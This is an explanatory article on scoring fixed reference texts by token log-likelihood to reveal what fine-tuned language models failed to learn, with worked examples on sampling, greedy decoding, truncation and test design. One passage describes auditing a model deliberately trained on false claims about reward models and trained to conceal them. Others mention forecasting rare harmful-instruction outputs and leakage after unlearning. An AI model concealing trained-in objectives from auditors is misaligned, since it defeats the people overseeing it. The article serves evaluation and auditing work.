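# Using token likelihoods of reference texts to reveal what fine-tuned language models have not learned

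## Fine-tuning, token likelihoods and what it means not to have learned something

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that already works, on a comparatively small set of examples, to change how it responds. A developer may want the model to answer questions instead of merely continuing them, to follow a firm's house rules, or to take up facts it lacked. People usually judge the result by reading what the fine-tuned model writes. Another way is to take texts that somebody wrote beforehand, some right and some wrong, and read off how probable the model makes each of them. A text that serves this purpose is a reference text: the tester fixes it in advance, and the model scores it without having generated it. The model as it stood before the fine-tuning is the starting model. (Papers on preference training call it the "reference model", which has nothing to do with reference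 texts.)

### From tokens to log-likelihood

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To write, the software draws a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) instead fix the response and compute the probability the model gives it. They give the example of the prompt "What is the capital of Japan?" with the response "The capital is Tokyo."

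Suppose that this answer, without its full stop, makes four tokens, and that a model gives them the following probabilities (the numbers are invented): 0.5 for "The", 0.8 for "capital", 0.9 for "is" and 0.6 for "Tokyo". Each figure is conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The chain rule of probability says that the probability of the whole answer y to the prompt x is the product of these conditional probabilities:

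p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × p(y₄ | x, y₁, y₂, y₃)

Here the product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.216. Products of hundreds of such factors become too small to handle, so people add their logarithms instead. The log-likelihood of the answer is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 − 0.51 = −1.53. Natural logarithms give values in nats, and a difference of 2.3 nats is a factor of ten in probability.

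If the model gives "Kyoto" a probability of 0.05 in the last position, "The capital is Kyoto" scores −4.02. The right answer scores 2.48 nats higher than this wrong one. This difference, called the margin, comes entirely from the last token and means that the model gives the right answer twelve times the probability of the wrong one.

*The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) writes the probability of a string as the same product with one more factor, the probability of the symbol that ends the string. Without that factor, 0.216 is the probability that an answer *begins* with these four tokens, including answers that go on to discuss the city's population. If the end symbol has a probability of 0.7, the complete answer has a probability of 0.151, or a log-probability of −1.89 nats.

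Perplexity is e raised to the negative of the average log-likelihood per token. For the four-token answer, it is e^0.383, or about 1.5, as if the model were choosing at each step among one and a half equally likely tokens. Cohere's *Understanding the Generate Fine-tuning Results*, a guide to one of the company's older products, compares a model before and after training on Shakespeare. On the opening of "To be, or not to be", the average log-likelihood per token rises from −2.99 to −1.12, so the perplexity falls from about 20 to about 3. This is a large gain, but it is on a single, unusually famous passage and doesn't show whether the model learned Shakespeare in particular or old verse in general. Scoring a speech by Marlowe under both models would have helped to distinguish the two.

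### What training does to these numbers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with example answers. For each pair, the training procedure computes the log-likelihood of the example answer, uses its negative as the loss, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce that loss. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), which applies this method to expert solutions of physics problems, describes it as raising the probability of tokens in the expert's answer, which makes the whole answer a more probable continuation of the problem.

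How hard the loss pushes on a token's score depends on the probability the model already gives that token. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break each training step into parts, one of which is the model's predicted probabilities minus the desired ones. At the "Tokyo" position above, the loss pushes the score of "Tokyo" up in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the score of "Kyoto" down in proportion to 0.05. The upward push therefore shrinks as the example answer becomes more likely, and a wrong token that is already unlikely gets little direct push down. But all answers share the same parameters, so a step that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

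During training, the model predicts each token of the example answer given the answer's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something different, a method called teacher forcing. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, argues that teacher forcing limits how much a model can explore and generalise. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, contrasts it with ordinary use, when the model continues from its own tokens.

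Scoring a reference text also uses teacher forcing, which is an advantage here because it lets the tester examine contexts that the model's own writing would seldom reach. The 0.6 for "Tokyo" after "The capital is" would be the same even if the model almost never began an answer with "The". Scoring also takes little compute, since the usual architecture prevents each position from using later tokens and one pass through the model therefore gives the probability of every token in the text.

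Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one answer better than the other. It adjusts the model's parameters to increase the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's, usually measuring how much each probability has changed from the starting model.

Fine-tuning a model on one collection of text does not necessarily raise the likelihood it assigns to another. Oyama and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, with a version that other developers had fine-tuned on Tulu 3, a public collection of prompts and answers. After fine-tuning, the average log-likelihood of Tulu 3 answers rose from −188.5 to −145.2, but on Infinity-Instruct, a different collection, it fell from −54.6 to −64.5.

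### Likely and unlikely outputs

With a vocabulary of 60,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁹ possible four-token answers, and nearly all have probabilities close to zero. The high-probability region is the set of outputs that a model gives relatively high probability for a given prompt, and most of its samples come from this region. The low-probability region contains the outputs that the model would rarely or never produce in any number of samples a tester could realistically draw.

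*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains why n random draws can only estimate probabilities larger than about 1/n. When the true probability is far smaller, the count is almost always zero, so sampling can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. The paper's method samples random inputs, whereas a tester of fine-tuning would sample answers to one prompt, but the same arithmetic applies. Log-likelihoods of a reference text distinguish the two values easily, because they become −23 and −46.

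Correct answers can have low probability. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding sentences in rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places. The model got 51% right when the correct answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found the same pattern in OpenAI's o1 on shift ciphers, where accuracy fell from 92% to 47%. Newer models have replaced both, and the figures measure the accuracy of generated answers, not likelihoods. They still show why calling a text improbable requires specifying the model and the prompt. The sentences were unlikely as English text, but a model that had mastered the cipher would assign them a probability close to 1 given the coded message.

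Likelihood also depends on length. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, on models of at most 2.8 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning raised the average log-likelihood of the example answers from about −130 to about −90. A log-likelihood of −90 is a probability of roughly 10⁻³⁹, so even the fine-tuned model would almost never produce that exact answer when sampled. For anything longer than a phrase, whether an answer lies in a high- or low-probability region therefore has to be judged by comparing it with other answers of similar length to the same prompt.

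### Three meanings of "not learned"

People mean different things when they say that a model "has not learned" something, and what a tester has to measure depends on the meaning.

People who say a fine-tuned model has not learned something may mean that the correct output is still improbable. For example, a clinic might move from 12 Mill Road to 40 Mill Road and fine-tune a model on letters that give the new address. When asked for the address, the model gives "40" a probability of about one in ten thousand, hardly more than before fine-tuning.

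A model has also failed to learn something if fine-tuning makes the correct output more probable, but raises the probability of a matched wrong output just as much. Suppose a shop delivers two days after each order and fine-tunes a model on its emails. For an order placed on Monday, "Your parcel will arrive on Wednesday" becomes far more likely, but so does "Your parcel will arrive on Thursday", by the same amount. The model has learned the wording of the emails but not the delivery rule.

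A fine-tuned model may also assign a higher likelihood to the correct output than to the wrong one only where the starting model already did. For example, suppose a travel agent fine-tunes a model on a list of capitals. The model scored Paris above Lyon for France before fine-tuning and still does, but it also still scores Sydney above Canberra for Australia.

Invented log-likelihoods make the three patterns easier to see:

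| Correct / wrong answer | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 12 Mill Road | −9.5 | −9.2 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Wednesday / Thursday | −14.0 | −6.0 | −14.0 | −6.0 |
| Paris / Lyon | −0.5 | −0.2 | −4.0 | −4.5 |
| Canberra / Sydney | −2.5 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

The "Correct, after" column is enough to find the clinic's problem. Finding the shop's problem requires comparing the correct answer's score with a wrong answer's. Finding the travel agent's requires comparing scores with the starting model's, both on items that model got right and on items it got wrong. A model can also have one of these failures without another. For example, it may give −30 to a correct but oddly worded sentence and −38 to its wrong counterpart. It then separates the two very well but will almost never write either.

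The shop's pattern is common in real training. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on only the better answer in each pair and tracked the log-likelihood of other texts. Early in training, it rose for the worse answers, which the model never saw, and for paraphrases and even unrelated English sentences. All of these later fell back. The log-likelihood of shuffled words fell from the start. When a question was paired with the answer to a different training question, that answer's log-likelihood kept rising throughout training, though more slowly than the right answer's. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as an explanation for why some fabricated answers become more common after fine-tuning. *ORPO* (2024), which proposes a method of preference training, reports that chosen and rejected answers also rose together in OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, and that the rejected answers sometimes ended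 up more probable. A rising log-likelihood on correct answers is therefore weak evidence of learning on its own.

*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers suggestive evidence of the travel agent's pattern. Ye and colleagues sorted factual questions by how often the starting model, LLaMA-3-8B, completed the fact correctly over many samples and phrasings, then fine-tuned it on 1,920 facts of middling familiarity. Accuracy on held-out questions, averaged over the five levels of familiarity, was 57.5%. It was 90.7% on facts that the starting model had completed correctly more than 75% of the time, and 0.8% on facts it had never completed correctly. The test questions were not in the training data, so fine-tuning could not be expected to teach the missing facts, and the study scored generated answers, not likelihoods. Still, someone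 who saw only the 57.5% average might credit fine-tuning with knowledge the model already had.

### What the probabilities stand for

All three meanings assume that the correct output ought to have a particular probability. Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that people often don't settle what that probability should be, and that a language model's probabilities could have any of three targets.

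Wagner and Abend use the example of a biased coin. Say it lands heads 60% of the time (the figure is added here). If the model's probabilities represent the frequency of text, "heads" should be as likely as it is in writing about coin tosses, where the word may be over-represented. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that models favour heads even when the coin is described as fair in the prompt. If the probabilities represent the best response to "Which side will it land on?", heads should have a probability of 1, because someone who always calls heads is right most often. If they represent the frequency of events, heads should have a probability of 0.6.

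Each stage of training changes what the model is fitted to. The first, large-scale training on general text, fits it to how often texts occur. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but uses answers that people selected for being helpful, so the model now fits a distribution of good responses. Training on rewards goes further, since each reward belongs to a single output and the model would maximise reward by putting all probability on the highest-scoring one. In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. None of these stages fits the model to how often events occur, unless the texts report events faithfully and in proportion, which they often do not. Wagner and Abend mention models that are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

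They conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to state it rather than infer it from token probabilities. They concede that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, meaning that they do not match how often the model is right. Many published papers instead treat token probabilities as usable estimates of event probabilities.

For tests with reference texts, the objection counts mainly against reading a probability of 0.6 on "Tokyo" as meaning that the model is 60% sure. It is much weaker against comparing right and wrong answers before and after training, because the target there is the set of responses the training was meant to favour. The tester still has to say which target applies. A fine-tuned model that puts 0.99 on "heads" has a gap of 0.39 if it was meant to reproduce the coin's 0.6 probability of heads, and almost no gap if it was meant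 to predict the result of the toss. Wording raises the same issue. The model divides probability among "Tokyo", "It's Tokyo" and "The capital is Tokyo", so a low score for any of them is a failure only if the developer wanted that wording or wanted variety.

Two models compared by Oyama and colleagues show why the choice matters. One is an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning, and the other is the same model after preference training. The average log-likelihood of answers from the Tulu 3 collection dropped from −125.7 in the first to −149.7 in the second. This is a loss of 24 nats per answer if the goal is to reproduce that text, but it doesn't prove that the model's responses got better or worse, since preference training does not aim to keep matching the text. Oyama and colleagues also measured how much the prompt helps, by subtracting each answer's log-likelihood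 without its prompt from its log-likelihood with it. That difference rose slightly, from 97.3 to 99.6, so on average the prompts raised the answers' likelihood at least as much as before, even though the answers themselves had become less likely.

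## Why a model's own samples can hide what it has not learned

A tester who reads a fine-tuned model's answers learns what the model usually writes, but very little about correct answers that it seldom or never writes.

### Samples follow the model's own probabilities

An answer with probability p appears about once in every 1/p samples. If a correct answer is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. At 0.1 per token, the probability falls to one in 10²⁰.

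If a model gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.5, a tester who draws a thousand samples has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing that answer. At 0.1 per token, the chance is practically zero. The tester will almost certainly see no correct samples in either case. Scoring the answer takes one pass and gives log-likelihoods of −13.9 and −46.1, which are 32 nats apart.

Sampling can hide progress as well as failure. If fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a 20-token answer from 0.1 to 0.5, the whole answer becomes about 10¹⁴ times more likely, yet a thousand samples from the model would almost certainly not contain it either before or after fine-tuning.

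The chance of seeing an answer at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, rearrange this to find how many samples someone needs to extract a memorised passage with a chosen probability P:

n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

It takes about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million answer. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B, an openly available model. They drew 1,000 continuations for each passage, and the results matched what the formula predicted from a single scoring query.

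Samples are less informative about longer texts, even those a model has learned extremely well. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024), Llama 3.1 8B gives the tokens of an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* an average probability of about 99%, yet text sampled from the model will typically depart from the excerpt after about 100 tokens. So if a long reference text never appears among the samples, that is no evidence that the model hasn't learned it.

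### What greedy decoding leaves out

Many tests use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every position. The same prompt then always gives the same answer, and the tester learns only which token was most probable at each position. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51, the output is wrong every time. Fine-tuning that raised the right token's probability from 0.01 to 0.49 would seem to have had no effect, although a further rise to 0.51 would make the output right every time.

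Greedy decoding can also start producing the right answer without that answer becoming any more probable. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.2 before fine-tuning and one wrong answer has 0.5. If the right answer stays at 0.2 after fine-tuning but five wrong answers now have 0.16 each, greedy decoding produces the right one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes this effect in small models trained from scratch. At 12 million parameters, models trained on data with random errors solved 46.7% of problems under greedy decoding, against 31.7% for models trained on data with coherent errors. A likelihood comparison at that size showed no preference for the correct answers, so the paper treats the gap as a difference in behaviour, not evidence of a preference.

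In a longer answer, one second-ranked token is enough to stop greedy decoding from reproducing the reference text. Hayes and colleagues gave the larger Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage and tested whether it would continue with the next 50. Greedy decoding matched the first 36 of these, then went wrong because the right token ranked second. Given the correct preceding text, every later token ranked first. Greedy decoding therefore never produces this passage, while sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produces it 16.2% of the time.

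The greedy continuation was also less probable overall than the passage it failed to match. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives an extreme hypothetical case in which the top token has a probability of 99% at the first position and only 1% at each of the next 49, so the greedy text has a total probability of about 10⁻⁹⁸. Greedy decoding may thus always produce an answer that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

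Tests that use greedy decoding can be especially misleading for unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) asked models which bus number had replaced route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer, 669, came from a news article that the models were supposed to have forgotten. Under greedy decoding, one model produced a disclaimer about the BBC and external websites, but at least one of 64 samples from the same model gave 669.

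A control model retrained without the material also gave 669 in at least one of its 64 samples, so a single 669 doesn't prove that unlearning failed. Comparing the probability of 669 with that of 668 or 667 under both models would be more informative than counting how often 669 appears.

Drawing more samples reveals some of what greedy decoding misses. In *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), random decoding needed between 3 and 81 samples per text to reveal more memorised sequences than greedy decoding. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, for every model tested, the average toxicity of 1,024 sampled answers to a query was well above what greedy decoding showed. These behaviours were common enough to find by sampling, but a correct answer with a probability of one in 10²⁰ is too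 rare.

### What truncation removes

Software that samples from a model often truncates its next-token distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each position. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 0.9. Both set the probability of all other tokens to zero.

If truncation removes even one token of a correct answer, that exact answer will never be sampled. For this reason, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines the probability of generating a target text for a model and a decoding rule together. Even an entirely accurate model can lose correct answers this way. For example, a model asked to name any month might give all twelve nearly equal probability, but top-k sampling with k = 10 would make at least two of them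 impossible.

Lowering the temperature has a milder effect, sharpening the distribution before sampling. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.988 and 0.012, so the less likely one becomes rare but stays possible.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often truncation would exclude words that people chose. It used 5,261 human-written texts (1,947 pieces of fiction, 1,314 Wikipedia articles and 2,000 news reports). Five open models, from GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to Falcon2-11B (11 billion), ranked their whole vocabularies at every position, given the preceding text. The study then checked whether each decoding rule would have kept the writer's next token.

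| Decoding rule | Share of human-chosen tokens excluded |
|---|---|
| Greedy (k = 1) | 49.5% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Nucleus, total 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Nucleus, total 0.95 | 3.9% |

Human writers mostly chose a token at or near the top of the model's list and occasionally one from far down. The median rank of their tokens was between 1 and 2, but the mean ranged from about 50 for news to 155 for Wikipedia. Between 4% and 7% of their tokens ranked below 100th.

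The excluded tokens were mainly in content words, such as nouns and verbs. In a separate analysis of 600 texts with three smaller GPT-2 models, top-k sampling with k = 10 would have excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words and 12.0% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". This matters for fine-tuning because a new fact or rule usually depends on a content word.

Small exclusion rates can also add up over a sentence. If exclusions were independent, a rate of 8.1% per token would leave only about 18% of 20-token sentences with no excluded tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions can depend on one another, so the true share may be quite different.

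The study is limited as evidence about fine-tuning because it doesn't compare models before and after fine-tuning, and it covers only English texts of at most 256 tokens and models released between 2019 and 2024. Also, when a writer chooses an unlikely word, the words the model gave a higher probability aren't necessarily wrong. On the other hand, the fiction and Wikipedia texts were probably in the models' training data, so the figures may be too low.

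In one comparison, nucleus sampling at 0.9 excluded 8.8% of human-chosen tokens, while a rule that keeps every token above a small fixed probability excluded 4.2%. A word that never appears in samples may therefore be missing because of the decoder, and more training would then be the wrong remedy. Scoring the word under the untruncated distribution shows whether the model gives it a reasonable probability.

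### Rare failures and small samples

Suppose a tester draws 200 independent samples and finds no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1.5% would still produce no failures about 5% of the time, since 0.985²⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the tester can conclude only that the rate is below about 1.5%. A service that answers 100,000 questions a day could still give about 1,500 bad answers. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 samples without a failure.

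The calculation also applies only to the prompts the tester drew from. Two hundred good answers to one question don't show how the model will answer other questions, and a failure may be concentrated in a few of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use receive billions a day.

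Jones and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no result for each query with the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. Even a set of queries with no observed failures is then informative, because some queries were much more likely to fail than others. They took the ten highest probabilities in a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries, fitted a trend to them and extended it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

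They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base models behind them. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. The forecasts are unstable because the ten highest values in a small test set depend heavily on which queries it happens to include, but they are still more useful than a count of zero.

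### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

A scoring pass gives the probability of one text after one prompt. Directly calculating how likely a model is to produce a certain output across a huge range of possible prompts would require running them all. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, ICLR 2025) studies a simple version of this problem, which is how often a chosen token will be the model's most probable next token when inputs are drawn at random.

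The researchers used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal strings and jumbled English words. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would usually estimate the probability as zero.

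The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weights each hit to correct for the change. A hit on an input that is a thousand times more likely under the new distribution than under the original counts as a thousandth of a hit. One version changed the probability of each input token separately and did better on the smaller models. Another accounted for how tokens act together and did better on the larger ones.

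Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to values inside the model, or to its output scores, and extending it to cases they had not observed. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. It also doesn't require finding an input that produces the rare output, which may be practically impossible.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the two did the work, concedes that the setting is unrealistic, since a developer worried about a single token could block it. The experiments also used inputs whose tokens were drawn independently, unlike those in real prompts. The lesson for testing fine-tuned models is to fix the prompt and the text wherever possible, so that nothing needs estimating.

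### Easy prompts and single answers

Even a very large sample doesn't show what a model has learned if the prompts call for answers that the starting model would have given anyway. With the travel agent's list of capitals, for instance, a question about France doesn't show whether the model learned the list, because the starting model already favoured Paris, but a question about Australia reveals that it didn't.

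If the starting model gets 90 of 100 test questions right and the fine-tuned model gets 92, fine-tuning produced a net gain of two correct answers out of a possible ten. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason to expect such small changes. They hypothesise that fine-tuning mostly reweights behaviour the model already had, because it typically uses a small fraction of the computing power of the original training. They add that changes in behaviour may not be apparent from outputs alone.

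Sampling one good answer also reveals little about how likely the model is to give other good answers to the same prompt. Suppose a museum fine-tunes a model on its visitor information, and visitors can get there by bus, tram or ferry. The model recommends the bus, and the tester marks the answer correct. The model might recommend the ferry in 1% of its answers or in one in a billion. Twenty samples would not mention the ferry 82% of the time at the 1% rate, and almost always at the lower rate. Comparing the likelihoods the model assigns to "Take the ferry" and "Take the bus" after the same prompt distinguishes the two cases immediately.

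### Ranking a model's own completions

Some auditing methods compute likelihoods on text the model itself generated. In perplexity differencing, an auditor has the fine-tuned model continue thousands of short, unrelated openings, such as a few words from a web page. The auditor then computes the perplexity of each continuation under the fine-tuned model and under another model, usually the starting model, and reads the continuations with the largest gaps. If somebody had secretly trained the model to praise a brand of tea, a continuation that praised it might rank near the top, with a perplexity of 2 under the fine-tuned model and 40 under the starting model.

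This is a good way to find out what fine-tuning added, because the auditor doesn't need to guess the subject. But the auditor can rank only what the model wrote. The clinic's model gives "40 Mill Road" a probability of one in ten thousand even when someone asks for the address, so the correct address will almost never appear in continuations of random text. The auditor could have the starting model write the continuations instead and look for those that fine-tuning made less likely. That would help reveal what fine-tuning removed, but the new address would still be missing because it is improbable under both models.

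Diff Mining compares the starting and fine-tuned models without generating text. Kocher and colleagues run both models over the same ordinary text and, at each position, subtract the starting model's score for every token, before softmax, from the fine-tuned model's. With their suggested settings, they take the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of 30 positions in 1,000 texts, then list the tokens that occur most often among them. A model fine-tuned on documents about cakes may score "cake" higher even in text about something else.

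They applied this to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about what AI reward models, which score outputs during training, prefer, and had then trained to conceal those claims. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the claims. For instance, "chocolate" matched a claim that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it makes no sense. The choice of text affected the results. Spanish or multilingual text put colour words on the list, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish.

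When a claim has no matching token on the list, a tester can't tell whether the model failed to learn it or the text didn't bring it out. The conference abstract of *Diff Mining* mentions suppressed tokens as well as amplified ones, but both ways of compiling the list in the full paper keep only tokens whose scores increased. If fine-tuning should have raised a token's score and didn't, the token won't be on the list, and a tester can discover the failure only by naming the token in advance.

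### What samples show better

Samples are the better guide to what users will usually see. A log-likelihood measures the probability of one exact wording, when thousands of wordings may satisfy a user. Jones and colleagues faced this problem when measuring how likely a model was to give harmful instructions. They could compute the probability of one harmful sentence in a single pass, but it might not reflect how often the model gave useful instructions in some other form. Repeated sampling came closer to measuring that, but took much more computation.

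Likewise, if 190 out of 200 sampled answers give the museum's correct opening hours, the success rate for that prompt is probably between 91% and 98%, even if no single wording has a probability above one in 100,000. Samples also include the effects of a model continuing from its own mistakes, which teacher forcing leaves out. If the tester uses the same settings as the finished product, samples include the effects of its decoding rule too.

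## Choosing reference texts the model finds likely and unlikely

Scoring is quick, so most of the work in a likelihood test is choosing the texts. A test set usually needs both answers that the model would probably give and answers that it would almost never give, with a correct and an incorrect version of each text. Scoring only likely answers reveals little more than sampling would, while a test with only unlikely answers may find errors that no user will ever see.

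### Which model decides what is likely

The tester has to say which model defines "likely", as the example of the clinic that moved to 40 Mill Road shows. The starting model gives the old address a high probability and the new one a very low one. If fine-tuning works, the new address becomes the likely one. An outside model with no information about the clinic would probably give both addresses a low probability.

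For testing what fine-tuning taught, the starting model's scores are usually the best way to sort the reference texts. Training doesn't change these scores, and the texts with low scores include the correct answers that fine-tuning had to make more likely. If the tester used the fine-tuned model's scores instead, "40 Mill Road" would count as likely if training worked and as unlikely if it failed, so the unlikely group would contain only failures by definition. The fine-tuned model's scores are better suited to studying what its users will usually see.

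A text that scores low under the starting model may score about the same after fine-tuning. *JUMP* (2026) presents a method for detecting whether a text was in the fine-tuning data of a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The method focuses on tokens that the starting model predicted with low confidence. For 23.7% of about 256,000 such tokens, the scores from the starting and fine-tuned models differed by less than 0.05. Some tokens may stay hard to predict after fine-tuning, and a model can learn the general pattern of a field without learning a particular passage.

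An outside measure helps when a company doesn't release the starting model's probabilities, or when the tester wants to compare several models on the same groups of texts. *Embers of Autoregression* used GPT-2 to estimate how probable sentences were before testing GPT-4 on them. Other measures need no language model. *JUMP* includes a variant that picks the rarest tokens according to counts from 30,000 passages of web text, so the choice doesn't depend on the texts under test. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports the number of characters per token under 13 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Tokenizers pack common text into few tokens, so an answer that needs many tokens for its length is probably unlike most training text. The results were largely consistent across tokenizers and varied most on a task whose answers were mostly digits.

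These outside measures ignore the prompt, a weakness that matters for tasks such as the cipher. If the starting model's probabilities are available, the tester should check the groups against that model's scores for each answer given the prompt.

### Sorting and scoring with the same numbers

A tester can also create a false result by using the same scores to sort texts and then to compare them. Suppose a model has learned nothing about a rule, and its log-likelihoods for correct and incorrect texts are independent and normally distributed, both with a mean of −20 nats and a standard deviation of 5. The average margin between correct and incorrect texts would then be zero.

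Now the tester sorts the pairs by the score of the correct text and splits them in half. The correct texts average about −16 nats in the top half and about −24 in the bottom half, while the incorrect texts average −20 in both. The margin is therefore about +4 nats in the "likely" half and −4 in the "unlikely" half. The model seems to have learned the rule for likely texts and its reverse for unlikely ones, although it has learned neither.

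Real pairs share most of their words, so their scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the false difference between the halves shrinks from 8 nats to 0.8, which could still mislead someone looking for small effects.

Sorting by the starting model's scores reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the margin gain uses those scores too. Correct texts that scored especially low before fine-tuning will tend to score a little closer to the average under any other model, so their margins will seem to have grown. The tester can instead sort with an outside model, or sort each pair by the average score of its correct and incorrect texts, which favours neither as long as their scores vary by similar amounts. The tester can also run the same comparison on a model fine-tuned on unrelated data, to see how much apparent gain the sorting alone produces.

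### Where the texts come from

The easiest way to get likely texts is to sample them from the starting model, but somebody has to check that they are correct. In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) used texts from other systems. They had four commercial services translate English sentences into German, then compared the results with human translations. They accepted a machine translation automatically if it matched the human one on the feature under test, checked it by hand if it matched a deliberately wrong version, and dropped it if it matched neither. This cut their pairs on subject-verb agreement from 31,978 to 6,701 and, they concede, probably removed some of the harder cases.

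Human writing is more varied than model output. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that it includes words that common decoding rules would exclude. It is therefore a good source of correct texts that a model would rarely write. But it also contains typing errors and other oddities, so a text with a low likelihood isn't always a useful test.

Editing an existing text gives the tester more control. Changing one feature of a correct text produces an incorrect version, as when Vamvas and Sennrich deleted "un" from the German word for "unexpectedly". Editing can also make a text less likely without making it wrong. *Embers of Autoregression* took sentences from news articles and used RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, to find replacements that were grammatical but improbable. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"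 Each replacement was as long as the original word, in letters or tokens.

Templates are sentence frames with slots for different words. They produce many texts of equal length, and the tester knows exactly how the texts differ. But the results depend on which words the tester puts in the slots, and filling the slots automatically can produce sentences that nobody would write.

The correct and incorrect versions should come from the same source. If people wrote the correct texts and a model wrote the incorrect ones, the likelihood margin would partly measure the difference between human and machine style.

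### The four-cell design

Combining two regions with two versions of each text gives four cells. For the shop that delivers two days after each order, a set for an order placed on Monday might look like this:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Likely under the starting model | Your parcel will arrive on Wednesday. | Your parcel will arrive on Thursday. |
| Unlikely under the starting model | Wednesday will see your parcel arrive. | Thursday will see your parcel arrive. |

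The useful comparison is between the two columns within each row. The top row scores higher than the bottom one because the tester chose the rows that way, so that difference is not a finding. If fine-tuning widens the gap between Wednesday and Thursday in both rows, the model has probably learned something about delivery dates. If the gap widens only in the top row, the model may have learned a stock sentence. If it widens only in the bottom row, the result would be odd enough to justify checking the texts for mistakes.

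All four sentences have six words, end with a full stop and use only common words. This matters because a longer text usually has a lower log-likelihood, and a single rare word can lower it more than the error under test does. The tester should count tokens rather than words, since the model's tokenizer may cut "Wednesday" into more pieces than "Thursday".

One of the two days may also be more common in the training data. The tester can control for this by adding orders placed on Tuesday, for which Thursday is correct and Wednesday is incorrect. A model that gives "Wednesday" a higher likelihood regardless of the order day will then do well on one set and badly on the other.

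*Embers of Autoregression* used similar matching to test counting. It compared numbers that are common in web text with numbers one or two above or below them that occur at most half as often. The common and less common numbers had the same average, so the common ones weren't easier merely because the lists to be counted were shorter. GPT-4 still counted much more accurately when the answer was a common number.

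A text can be unlikely because of its wording or because of the case it describes. "Your parcel will arrive on 2 March" is ordinary wording, but the case is unusual if the customer ordered on 28 February. A model might handle odd wording but fail when dates cross the end of a month, or the reverse. The tester should vary the wording and the case one at a time, or use a separate set of texts for each.

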